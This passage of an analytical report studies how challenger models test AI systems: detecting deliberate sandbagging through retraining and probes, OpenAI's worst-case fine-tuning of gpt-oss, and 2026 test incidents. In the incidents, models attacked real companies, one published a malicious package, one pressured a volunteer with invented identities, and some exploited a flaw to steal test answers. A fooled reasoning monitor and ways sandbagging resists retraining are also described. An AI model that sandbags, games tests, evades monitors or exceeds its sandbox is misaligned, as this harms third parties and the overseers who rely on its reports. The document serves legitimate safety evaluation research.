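Leaving tic-tac-toe aside, the method worked better than the auditors' final score suggests. No benign model gained more than 10 points on any other test, while Cedar and Oak gained at least 17 wherever they were hiding 10 or more. A cut-off of 15 points would have classified all five models correctly. However, such a cut-off is easy to choose once the answers are known, and it might not work on other models. It would also miss smaller amounts of hidden ability. Cedar was hiding 4 points on the programming test and gained 9 from training, barely more than the benign reference model's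 8.

### Why a higher score does not prove concealment

Training raised Oak's cybersecurity score by 36 points, but the trigger raised it by only 13. A validator who treated the retrained challenger's whole gain as hidden ability would have overstated that ability almost threefold.

The original Llama 3.3 helps to explain the rest. It scored 57% on the same puzzles, and 63% after the same kind of training. Oak's gain therefore breaks down roughly as follows:

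36 = 13 (returned with the trigger) + 16 (up to the original model's score) + 7 (beyond it)

The 16 points may reflect ability that the red team accidentally damaged or that the trigger only partly restored. The last 7 points roughly equal what an unaltered model gains from seeing a correct solution.

Suppose a validator retrains a production model and its score rises from 40% to 55%. The model may have been sandbagging. It may also have misunderstood what the test required, lost some skill during earlier training, or learned something new from the demonstration. Showing that the retraining revealed an existing ability rather than taught a new one would rule out only the last explanation, so the model may still have failed to use that ability for innocent reasons.

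For some decisions, the reason for the underperformance doesn't matter. If a developer wants to know how much harm a model could help cause, 55% is the better estimate. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on correct demonstrations before testing them for dangerous capabilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This is sensible because the training succeeds if no model still underperforms, whereas detecting sandbagging also requires not accusing benign models. The reason does matter when a validator must decide whether to trust the model, or its developer, with anything else.

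### Controls that would help

The most useful control is a benign model that gets the same training:

excess gain = suspect model's gain − benign model's gain

The published results include two possible controls for Cedar, the original Llama 3.3 that it came from and the smaller reference model. All figures are percentage points:

| Test | Cedar's gain | Original model's gain | Reference model's gain | Ability Cedar was hiding |
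|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 17 | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| Programming | 9 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Cybersecurity | 28 | 6 | 4 | 27 |
| Science | 17 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41 | 0 | 3 | 37 |

On the reasoning test, subtracting the original model's gain leaves 15 points, which is exactly the size of Cedar's hidden ability. Subtracting the reference model's gain leaves only 7. The correction is less accurate on other tests, and on the cybersecurity puzzles the uncorrected gain was closer to the actual hidden ability. A control is more useful for preventing false accusations. For example, Baobab's 10-point gain in science looks less suspicious when compared with the reference model's 6-point gain.

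The control also needs room to improve. The reference model already won or drew 97% of its tic-tac-toe games, so its 3-point gain is weak evidence of how much a benign model that starts at 28% would gain. Baobab's original model, which started at 18%, would have been a better control.

The original model would also have helped with prompting. After the contest, Taylor and colleagues found that sandbagging models generally gained more from the extra prompts than their originals did. Real auditors seldom have such a model. Developers usually keep earlier versions, but the researchers doubt that any would be both equally capable and known to be benign. They also acknowledge that Maple, which they had labelled benign, may not deserve the label, because in one of 3,200 tic-tac-toe transcripts it adopted a melodramatic persona and threatened to hunt down its captor.

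A single training run is also a noisy measurement. Yew and the reference model do the same calculations, so they should benefit about equally from a demonstration, but on the programming test the reference model gained 8 points and Yew gained none. The researchers used different learning rates for the two, and Yew's extra layers may have changed during training. These differences could explain some of the gap, but results probably also vary by several points between runs. A validator can train several copies on different demonstrations to see how much the results vary.

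The auditors probably inflated the gains further by saving each model at several stages of training and reporting the stage with the highest test score. If training had no effect and the scores at five stages each had an independent random error of 3 points, the best score would still be about 3.5 points above the true score on average. Choosing the stage on half of the questions and measuring the gain on the other half would avoid this.

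Training on poor demonstrations can provide another check. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on a weaker model's answers, and the locked models did better than their teacher. Imitation alone can't explain this, which suggests that the locked models already had some of the ability. A validator would still need a benign control, because ordinary models can surpass a weak teacher too.

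### Why a helpful-only challenger can miss sandbagging

The auditors also tried training the models not to refuse requests, as developers do to make helpful-only models. They used about 4,000 examples of helpful answers to harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's test performance improved, and most scores fell. The researchers tried other settings after the contest without success.

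The likely reason is that Cedar and Oak attempted the tasks and did them badly rather than refusing, so training them to comply had little to correct. If a developer made a helpful-only version of Cedar and the training didn't remove its sandbagging, both versions would solve about 31% of the cybersecurity puzzles, although Cedar can solve at least 58%. The validator would see no gap and might conclude that there was no hidden ability.

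Some earlier experiments had recovered hidden abilities by training away refusals. Taylor and colleagues point out that those experiments often used training examples much closer to the tests. Closer examples are more likely to recover hidden abilities, but they are also more likely to improve a benign model, which again creates a risk of falsely accusing it of hiding ability.

The researchers also suggest that training away refusals could cause sandbagging, because a model corrected only for open refusals might learn to comply on the surface while doing poor work. The contest didn't test this, but the two transcripts in which Anthropic's helpful-only model planned not to try too hard are consistent with it.

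Training on a different subject can also fail. One science demonstration raised Cedar's cybersecurity score by 17 points, because Cedar sandbagged on almost everything. A reasoning demonstration raised Oak's reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its cybersecurity score. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that training on one locked subject often unlocked others, but training on a subject they had never locked was much less effective.

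A model that sandbags selectively may reveal its ability in a dangerous subject only when the training covers that subject. Developers can easily produce correct demonstrations in harmless subjects, but would rather not write them for dangerous ones. The validator still needs a helpful-only challenger to get past refusals. To look for sandbagging too, the validator would have to train that challenger on at least one correct example from each test that matters.

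### How far the results apply

The red team trained underperformance directly into Cedar and Oak. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that came to sandbag for its own reasons might have to reason about when and how to do it, and auditors could catch it by reading that reasoning. Such a model might also be harder to retrain. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later, though still few.

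Both sandbagging models came from the same Llama model. All the tests had clear right answers, but in open-ended research there may be no correct demonstration to train on. The red team also couldn't train its models to evade detectors that read internal activity, so the probes had an easier task than they might in practice.

Taylor and colleagues don't give error rates, because they had only one blue team and ten models, counting the trial. Restoring the hidden ability of both sandbagging models in the main contest is encouraging, but two successes out of two are consistent with a true success rate as low as 16%. Several other methods, such as adding noise to a model's weights, looked promising only after everyone knew the answers. Adding noise tended to improve scores where a model was underperforming, but it could not show whether the underperformance was deliberate.

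### Work in 2026

Later experiments tested whether training still restores hidden ability under harder conditions. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* considers a developer whose only supervisors are weaker than the model it suspects of hiding ability. The researchers trained a model to sandbag on mathematics, science and programming, then tried to restore its performance. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always failed, because the model learned to fool the supervisor with its answers. Training the model to imitate the weak supervisor's answers before applying reinforcement learning worked much better. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* reports that the combination recovered 88% to 99% of full performance.

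That success depended on the model being unable to tell training from real use. When it could, recovery with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. A model that recognizes training can perform well until training ends and then sandbag again. A retrained challenger's score is therefore more convincing if the validator measures it under conditions that resemble real use.

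In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found another way for the training to fail. Their small models underperformed on mathematics only when the prompt indicated an audit. After one of them was trained on 50 correct solutions, its accuracy under audit went from 4% to 1%. The training examples contained no sign of an audit, so the model practised only in the situation where it already did well. Cedar and Oak sandbagged by default, so the UK team's demonstrations automatically covered the situation in which they underperformed. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that a validator should train the challenger on prompts just like those in the test.

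Another weakness of reinforcement learning is that it can only reward good answers the model actually produces. If a model answers correctly once in 100,000 attempts, a run of 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of including a correct answer. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform selectively during reinforcement learning. These models resisted attempts to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research while still doing well on related tasks. The researchers also found that leading models sometimes reasoned about holding back in this way when they had enough information about their training. This shows that such models can think of the strategy, but not that they would carry it out successfully in an ordinary training run.

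Progress on detection has been more modest. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes small add-ons that train a model to report behaviours it has learned. With an add-on, the two UK sandbagging models reported sandbagging-like behaviour in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models that had other faults but did not sandbag. If two models in five are sandbagging, as in the UK contest, one such report raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 40% to about 58%. Sampling many responses from the same model would give a more precise rate, but an auditor would also need to know how much that rate varies among benign models. The reports did not describe what the UK models were doing. *Introspection Adapters* presents this as a signal where earlier methods had found none, but that overlooks the single demonstration that exposed Cedar.

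Soopal and colleagues also showed why detectors need benign controls. A probe trained to distinguish a sandbagging model from its unaltered original flagged 99% of the examples from models with harmless extra training, because it had learned to recognize retraining rather than sandbagging. Probes trained against matched benign models worked well within one training run, but met the researchers' preset standard on only one of five new runs. A detector that used only the models' answers worked at first, but did little better than chance after the researchers twice retrained the sandbagging model to avoid it.

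Knowing more about how sandbagging works inside a model might lead to better detectors. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) offers an account of how it works, but warns that the same knowledge could help someone train a model to resist an audit.

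## OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of *open-weight* models that anyone can download, run and alter, OpenAI trained private versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work. OpenAI welcomed any new skills the training taught, because an attacker could teach them to the model too. By contrast, a validator who retrains a model to look for sandbagging wants to restore abilities it already has, so new skills distort the result.

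With a closed model, the developer can add filters, watch for misuse and shut off access. These measures don't work on a copy running on someone else's computer, and gpt-oss-120b is small enough to run on a single high-end processor. Its safety training comes with the download, but people routinely remove it. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release.

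The released model's own scores are therefore a poor guide to the risk. OpenAI wanted to estimate something else:

worst case = the greatest dangerous ability a plausible attacker could get by altering the weights

A helpful-only model could give too low an estimate, since it has lost its refusals but gained no skills.

### The assumed attacker

Any such estimate needs a limit on the attacker's resources, since someone with enough money and skill could build a dangerous model without gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled attacker with strong training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed the attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI then took the attacker's role, using its own best training methods. It made one version that no longer refused requests, and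 others trained further for biology or cybersecurity.

Computing costs alone might not stop such an attacker from building an equivalent model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, which could fall within the assumed budget. The attacker would also need training data, money for failed experiments and the expertise to run the training, which are probably bigger obstacles.

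OpenAI compared its retrained versions with o3, one of its closed models, and with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The open-weight models represented what an attacker could already download. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI used a helpful-only o3 for the biology tests and the ordinary o3 for the cybersecurity tests, where it refused only 0.7% of the time.

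### Biology results

The main biology tests covered different parts of the work:

| Test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | About equal |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | Below | 1 point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
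| ProtocolQA, finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench, finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The released model scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding web browsing, so the specialist training apparently contributed less. A helpful-only model with a browser might have reached fairly similar scores.

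The retrained version still scored below the expert baselines on both tests of debugging protocols, even though OpenAI had given it extra practice at this. This is the most reassuring result in the table, because a novice with a good written plan still has to work out why an experiment failed, and a model that can't diagnose the failure is much less useful for that.

According to METR (2025), an evaluator that reviewed OpenAI's methods, o3 had already exceeded the expert baseline on all four of OpenAI's biology tests except ProtocolQA, so whether a model counted as High could depend heavily on that test. One outside reviewer recommended leaving ProtocolQA out of the thresholds because it represents real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it and added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also fell short.

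The new test is useful because its protocols are not online, so a model can't have memorized them, but it has only 52 questions. A score of 30% would have a standard error of about 6 points, which would put it only one standard error below the baseline. That baseline is the 80th percentile among 12 experts, so it depends largely on the third- and fourth-best scores. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, and a score of 40% there would be about three standard errors below 54%.

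SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, provided four more tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and beat DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing by 3 to 5 points.

OpenAI had also tried to limit gpt-oss's biological knowledge by filtering hazardous material out of its training data and roughly halving the share of several biology datasets. To see whether the halving worked, Wallace and colleagues removed o4-mini's refusals and compared it with gpt-oss. o4-mini is an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. The two did about equally well in biology, so the reduction seems to have had little effect. The researchers suggest that attackers may therefore gain little by putting biology data back. However, other differences between the models may have hidden an effect, and the researchers concede elsewhere that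 restoring the filtered documents could make gpt-oss more capable.

### Cybersecurity results

Cybersecurity training made much less difference. OpenAI tested the model on professional-level "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. The retrained model scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, though within the margin of error, and 3 points below o3.

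The harder tests were five multi-step exercises in simulated computer networks. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of them without help, although Wallace and colleagues expected a human professional could complete all five. A score of zero doesn't rule out occasional success. OpenAI ran 30 trials per evaluation, and a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts would fail all 30 about 74% of the time. In 500 independent attempts, the same model would almost certainly succeed at least once.

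Repeated attempts also help with the puzzles, though less than one might think. Wallace and colleagues estimated the share solved within k attempts with this formula:

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α is below 1 when attempts tend to fail for the same reasons. If p is 10% and attempts are independent (α = 1), 14 attempts would solve 75% of the puzzles. With α = 0.44, it would take about 350. These values of p and α are invented, but the researchers' own fit gave a similar result, 367 attempts for 75%. An attacker searching a copy of some software for flaws might be able to make that many attempts. On a live system, hundreds of failed break-ins would probably attract attention.

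The training had little to correct because gpt-oss never refused these tasks. Browsing didn't help much either. Most failures came from weaknesses that have little to do with cybersecurity, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. None of the several other ways OpenAI tried to improve performance added more than 4 points.

These results suggest that gpt-oss had little hidden cybersecurity ability for an attacker to bring out. But software that manages time and tools for the model might fix some of its failures without further training. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple software for this, and cite earlier work in which more elaborate setups improved performance.

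### Absolute and marginal risk

A model's *absolute risk* is the danger it poses by itself, and its *marginal risk* is the danger its release adds beyond what people can already do with other models. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it could do little about misuse once the weights were public.

On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. The results on TroubleshootingBench, a test designed to resemble practical laboratory work, fit this conclusion less well, because both the original and the retrained gpt-oss beat all three open models by a statistically significant margin.

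The comparison was also uneven because OpenAI did not give the other open models the same training or tools. Suppose the training raises gpt-oss from 42% to 50% on some test, and the best rival scores 46% without it. The measured lead is 4 points. If the same training would also raise the rival by 8 points, to 54%, gpt-oss would add nothing to what an attacker could already achieve. The missing training therefore probably makes gpt-oss's marginal risk look larger than it was, which supports OpenAI's conclusion. However, OpenAI did not measure how dangerous the rivals could become, so the absolute danger from open models remains uncertain.

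Marginal risk also depends on timing. OpenAI initially compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during testing. Their release made gpt-oss look less exceptional, although it was no safer than before.

A developer that considered only marginal risk could approve every release in a dangerous series. If the best open model scores 40% on a test and 54% marks serious danger, five successive releases that each add only 3 points would take open models to 55%. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk too.

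### From a low score to a decision to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity even after this training. How far that conclusion justifies publishing the weights is an open question.

Infosecurity Magazine quotes Wallace describing the aim as a rough "upper bound" on the harm attackers could do, while the model card describes the cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds on the model's capability. Both can be right, because a lower bound on the model's capability may still be a rough upper bound on what attackers less skilled than OpenAI's team could do with it. Few people likely to misuse gpt-oss in 2025 would have had training methods as good as OpenAI's.

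Keeping the model below the threshold permanently requires more than that. In symbols:

R + E + D < T

R is the best score OpenAI reached, E is what a better effort could have added at the time, D is what later methods will add, and T is the threshold. OpenAI measured R, and its other attempts suggest that E was modest, but those attempts all came from one company. The UK sandbagging contest showed that one training method can succeed where another fails completely, so a second team with the same budget and no knowledge of OpenAI's approach would have given better evidence about E.

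OpenAI got outside advice from METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, who made 22 recommendations. It acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR's review was not meant to assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the research, though METR says the removal did not change its conclusions.

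T is harder for outsiders to judge because OpenAI has not published it. When METR asked for clear criteria for High capability, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Without T, nobody outside the company can calculate how much room the test results left for E and D. The missing threshold matters more because OpenAI also built the challenger, chose most of the tests and made the decision. Like a bank's development team, a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to build a weak challenger. The extra practice on protocols suggests that OpenAI made a serious effort, but a published threshold would let others check its conclusion.

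The comparison with o3 also leaves out the difference in access. If gpt-oss is weaker than o3 and o3 is below High, gpt-oss should be below High too. But people could use o3 only through services that OpenAI controlled. An equally capable open model poses more risk, because OpenAI cannot monitor its use or cut off a user who is planning an attack.

OpenAI's test did not cover actors with more resources than its assumed attacker, even though such actors might also make gpt-oss more dangerous. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. A novice could download that version without the skill or money that went into it, and the High threshold in biology is specifically about what novices can do.

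D is the least certain term. A bank that discovers a flaw in a credit model can stop using it, but as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, nobody can recall released weights. A developer therefore needs a margin large enough to cover years of improvement in training methods and in the tools people attach to models.

Wallace and colleagues describe the scores as one contribution to a decision that also depended on likely threats and available safeguards. The decision to release gpt-oss still looks reasonable, mainly because strong open rivals already existed and the extra training added very little in cybersecurity. The biology case is weaker, since it depends on two fairly small tests and an unpublished threshold.

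### How the comparison has aged

The yardstick, o3, was already slightly out of date when gpt-oss came out. OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and treated it as High in biology, so o3 was no longer the company's most dangerous model. In cybersecurity, o3 could not complete a simple network exercise unaided. A year later, in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at "Critical" in that category. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

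Open models have also improved quickly. Amazon (2026) released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. On Amazon's own software-engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4%, ahead of the previous-generation closed models GPT-5.5 (55.3%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (40.8%). The open Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, almost level with Claude Fable 5.2's 65.2%, but on a test of scientific research it scored 35.7% to Fable's 70.2%. These tests don't measure dangerous ability directly. However, gpt-oss failed at cybersecurity mostly because it was poor at long computer tasks in general, and newer open models have improved at those tasks.

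For gpt-oss, this progress is mostly reassuring. An attacker today would probably start with a stronger open model, so the availability of gpt-oss adds little risk. A developer releasing a new model has a harder problem, because showing that it is no more dangerous than existing open models is less reassuring now that those models are much more capable.

Such a test may also reveal more in larger models. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that removing safeguards increased dangerous capability more in larger models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists that model at 816 billion parameters, about seven times as many as gpt-oss-120b.

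The assumption about the attacker's expertise is also out of date. AI agents like the ones that devised safety training methods for Chen and colleagues could help an attacker who has money but little experience training models. A developer repeating OpenAI's test today should probably assume that more people can do this work, and let its own team use such agents.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new test of this kind in 2026. The closest equivalent comes from the AI company Thinking Machines, which released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites the OpenAI study and describes a simpler version of the method. The company trained both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on tasks involving cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found that they gave attackers no help beyond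 what existing open models provide.

Thinking Machines essentially ran a helpful-only test. It does not describe training the models to get better at dangerous work, so its result is weaker evidence about the worst case. In OpenAI's biology experiment, removing refusals and adding browsing accounted for most of the improvement, which suggests the simpler test may catch much of the risk. But that finding comes from one model and may not hold for models that start with different weaknesses.

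Thinking Machines also based its decision mainly on marginal risk. It reasoned that models at least as strong in these fields were already available, but acknowledged that this alone was not sufficient. The post gives no scores, so readers can't judge how close the models came to any threshold.

Thinking Machines proposes releasing future models in stages, which could address two weaknesses of OpenAI's test. Before publishing the weights, a developer can let outsiders fine-tune the model on the developer's own computers. More teams would then try to improve the model, and the developer could still withdraw access if one of them made it dangerous. Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next.

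## The risks of keeping a less restricted model, and who may test it

Someone has to build, store and run a less restricted model before using it for comparison, and in 2026 running such models caused real break-ins. Between July and September, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered other organizations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI and Britain's AISI also reported incidents that summer.

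### What happened in the tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises like the puzzles OpenAI gave gpt-oss. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude attacked real systems in seven runs, each involving roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

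Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company, which shared a name with its fictional target, and attacked it anyway. An internal research model broke into unrelated systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real. Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

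Meta's incident became public in early August. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* quotes Meta's explanation that Irregular, an outside testing company, had given the model internet access by mistake. Irregular had also built the environments in which Anthropic's models misbehaved. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), an AI-written summary, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective after its investigation.

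Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, again in a test that Irregular ran. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model used basic techniques and stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google learned of this in late July. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google decided it did not have to tell the public. Google confirmed the incidents in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported them.

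These models were less restricted than the public versions, but they were not necessarily helpful-only models:

| Who reported it | Models | Safeguards | How the model got online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an internal model, early Opus 4.6 | No misuse classifiers, but at least the first three kept their safety training | Misconfiguration |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Unclear | Misconfiguration |
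| Google | A Gemini model | Unclear | Misconfiguration |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype | No production classifiers, and fewer refusals on cybersecurity | Models exploited an unknown flaw |
| AISI | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | No cybersecurity classifiers | Testers allowed it |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the models in its first three incidents were not helpful-only. OpenAI's models were closer to helpful-only because OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test.

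### How the isolation failed

The misconfigured tests relied on the machines having no route to the internet, and nobody checked this well enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been relying largely on a single layer of defense. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Because several developers had hired the same tester, the same oversight could affect them all at once.

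Anthropic's prompts made the problem worse by wrongly stating that Claude had no internet access and setting no limits on where it could search. If Claude relied on that statement, it had some reason to treat any company it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic now tells testers to write a boundary as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a description, because an instruction still applies when the description turns out to be false.

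The break-ins also went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six that had attacked real systems, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read a random 1,000 of those transcripts would have had a 4% chance of seeing at least one. Before July, Anthropic mostly ran automated reviews on samples of its test transcripts after the runs had finished. That is a reasonable way to estimate how often a common behaviour occurs, but a poor way to catch a rare and serious one.

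OpenAI had restricted its models to installing software packages through an internal server (OpenAI, 2026). The models found a previously unknown flaw in the server's software, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Checking the network settings would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular, but it would not have stopped this one.

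AISI had deliberately left internet access on to test the models under the conditions a capable attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to try to pressure a volunteer programmer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

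Mythos 5 produced nine of the 10 runs, out of 43 attempts (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol produced one out of 35 (3%). Chance would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they were not, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The figures are therefore fair evidence that Mythos 5 could behave this way, but a weak basis for ranking the two models.

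No monitor covered the test itself. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

### How much the missing safeguards mattered

Anthropic later replayed its first three incidents through the safeguards it had left off. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would have blocked two. So the safeguards that frustrate security engineers who use a production model would also have protected the companies that Claude attacked.

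A different kind of monitor, which read the models' written reasoning after the fact, did worse. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated Mythos 5's repeated claims to be in a simulation as true. A validator who uses one language model to supervise another should therefore give the monitor facts it can check independently, such as a list of permitted addresses.

Safety training alone had not been enough to prevent severely harmful actions. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured exercise in simulation, Mythos 5 took such an action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they may behave better on a real network. But Mythos 5 had also said its surroundings were simulated when it was on the real internet, and Anthropic found that giving it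 clearer evidence that the setting was real did little to change its actions until that evidence became unambiguous.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and largely took Claude's stated belief that it was in a simulation at face value. By September, after looking more closely, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward that belief, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, but it also gives outsiders a reason to ask for transcripts as well as a developer's summary of them.

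### Theft and insider misuse

None of these incidents involved the theft of a model, which could do more lasting damage. How much worse it is to lose a challenger than to lose the production model depends on what a thief could do with each:

added harm = harm possible with the challenger − harm possible with the production model after the thief retrains it

Theft of a helpful-only model may be only slightly more dangerous than theft of the restricted version. Bowen and colleagues showed that retraining removes refusals cheaply, so a competent thief could do it themselves. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so it makes no difference which one is stolen. The thief would have Mythos 5 without its filters, and Anthropic judged that this model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

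The difference is larger when the developer has trained the challenger to be better at dangerous work, as OpenAI did with its unreleased versions of gpt-oss. A thief would then also get the results of specialist data and many failed experiments. Every extra copy must also be guarded. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype and cut off researchers' access to it. A validator could go further and delete a challenger after testing, keeping the training data and settings in case someone disputes the result. Rechecking would then be slower, and the records would need nearly as much protection as the model.

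Insiders can misuse a less restricted model without stealing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used it outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights or customer data.

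That response was fast, but it depended on a lucky tip. A helpful-only model would have offered the same contractors even more. The obvious precautions are to give few people access, for a limited time, and to record everything they ask. Logging matters more for a challenger than for a production model because the challenger will not refuse requests.

### Escape and publication

A helpful-only agent might be more likely than Mythos 5 to cause an incident like those of 2026, though nobody has shown this. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 rarely took harmful actions on its own initiative. But the incidents in the capture-the-flag exercises began with an instruction to attack something. A model trained to carry out instructions may be less likely to stop when the target appears to be the wrong one, so a validator should assume that it will continue.

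Many comparisons do not require the challenger to have a means of escape. It can answer chemistry questions, for example, without a command line, a browser or a network connection. The danger comes mainly from long computer tasks, where removing the tools would also lower the score. Even for these tasks, a validator can often copy the necessary software into the sandbox beforehand. AISI had given agents internet access partly so that they could download tools, and it now requires a specific justification for that access.

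Other researchers cannot tell whether a developer made a serious effort to train its challenger unless they know how it did so, but publishing those details can also help an attacker. Hiding the basic technique for removing refusals protects little, because that technique is already public.

Specialist data, tuned settings and the software around the model are harder to replace, so a developer has better reason to withhold them. It can still publish the scores, the computing budget and the number of approaches it tried, and show the rest to a reviewer under an agreement.

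### Unintended changes in character

Retraining can also change more than the validator intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never did.

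The code alone did not cause this, since the effect largely disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code for a security class. A comparison model trained to accept harmful requests complied with them but seldom volunteered such views. This is somewhat reassuring about helpful-only models, because their training is more like the comparison model's than like that of the model that deceived its users.

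Turner, Soligo and colleagues later found the effect with other kinds of training data, such as bad medical advice, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it.

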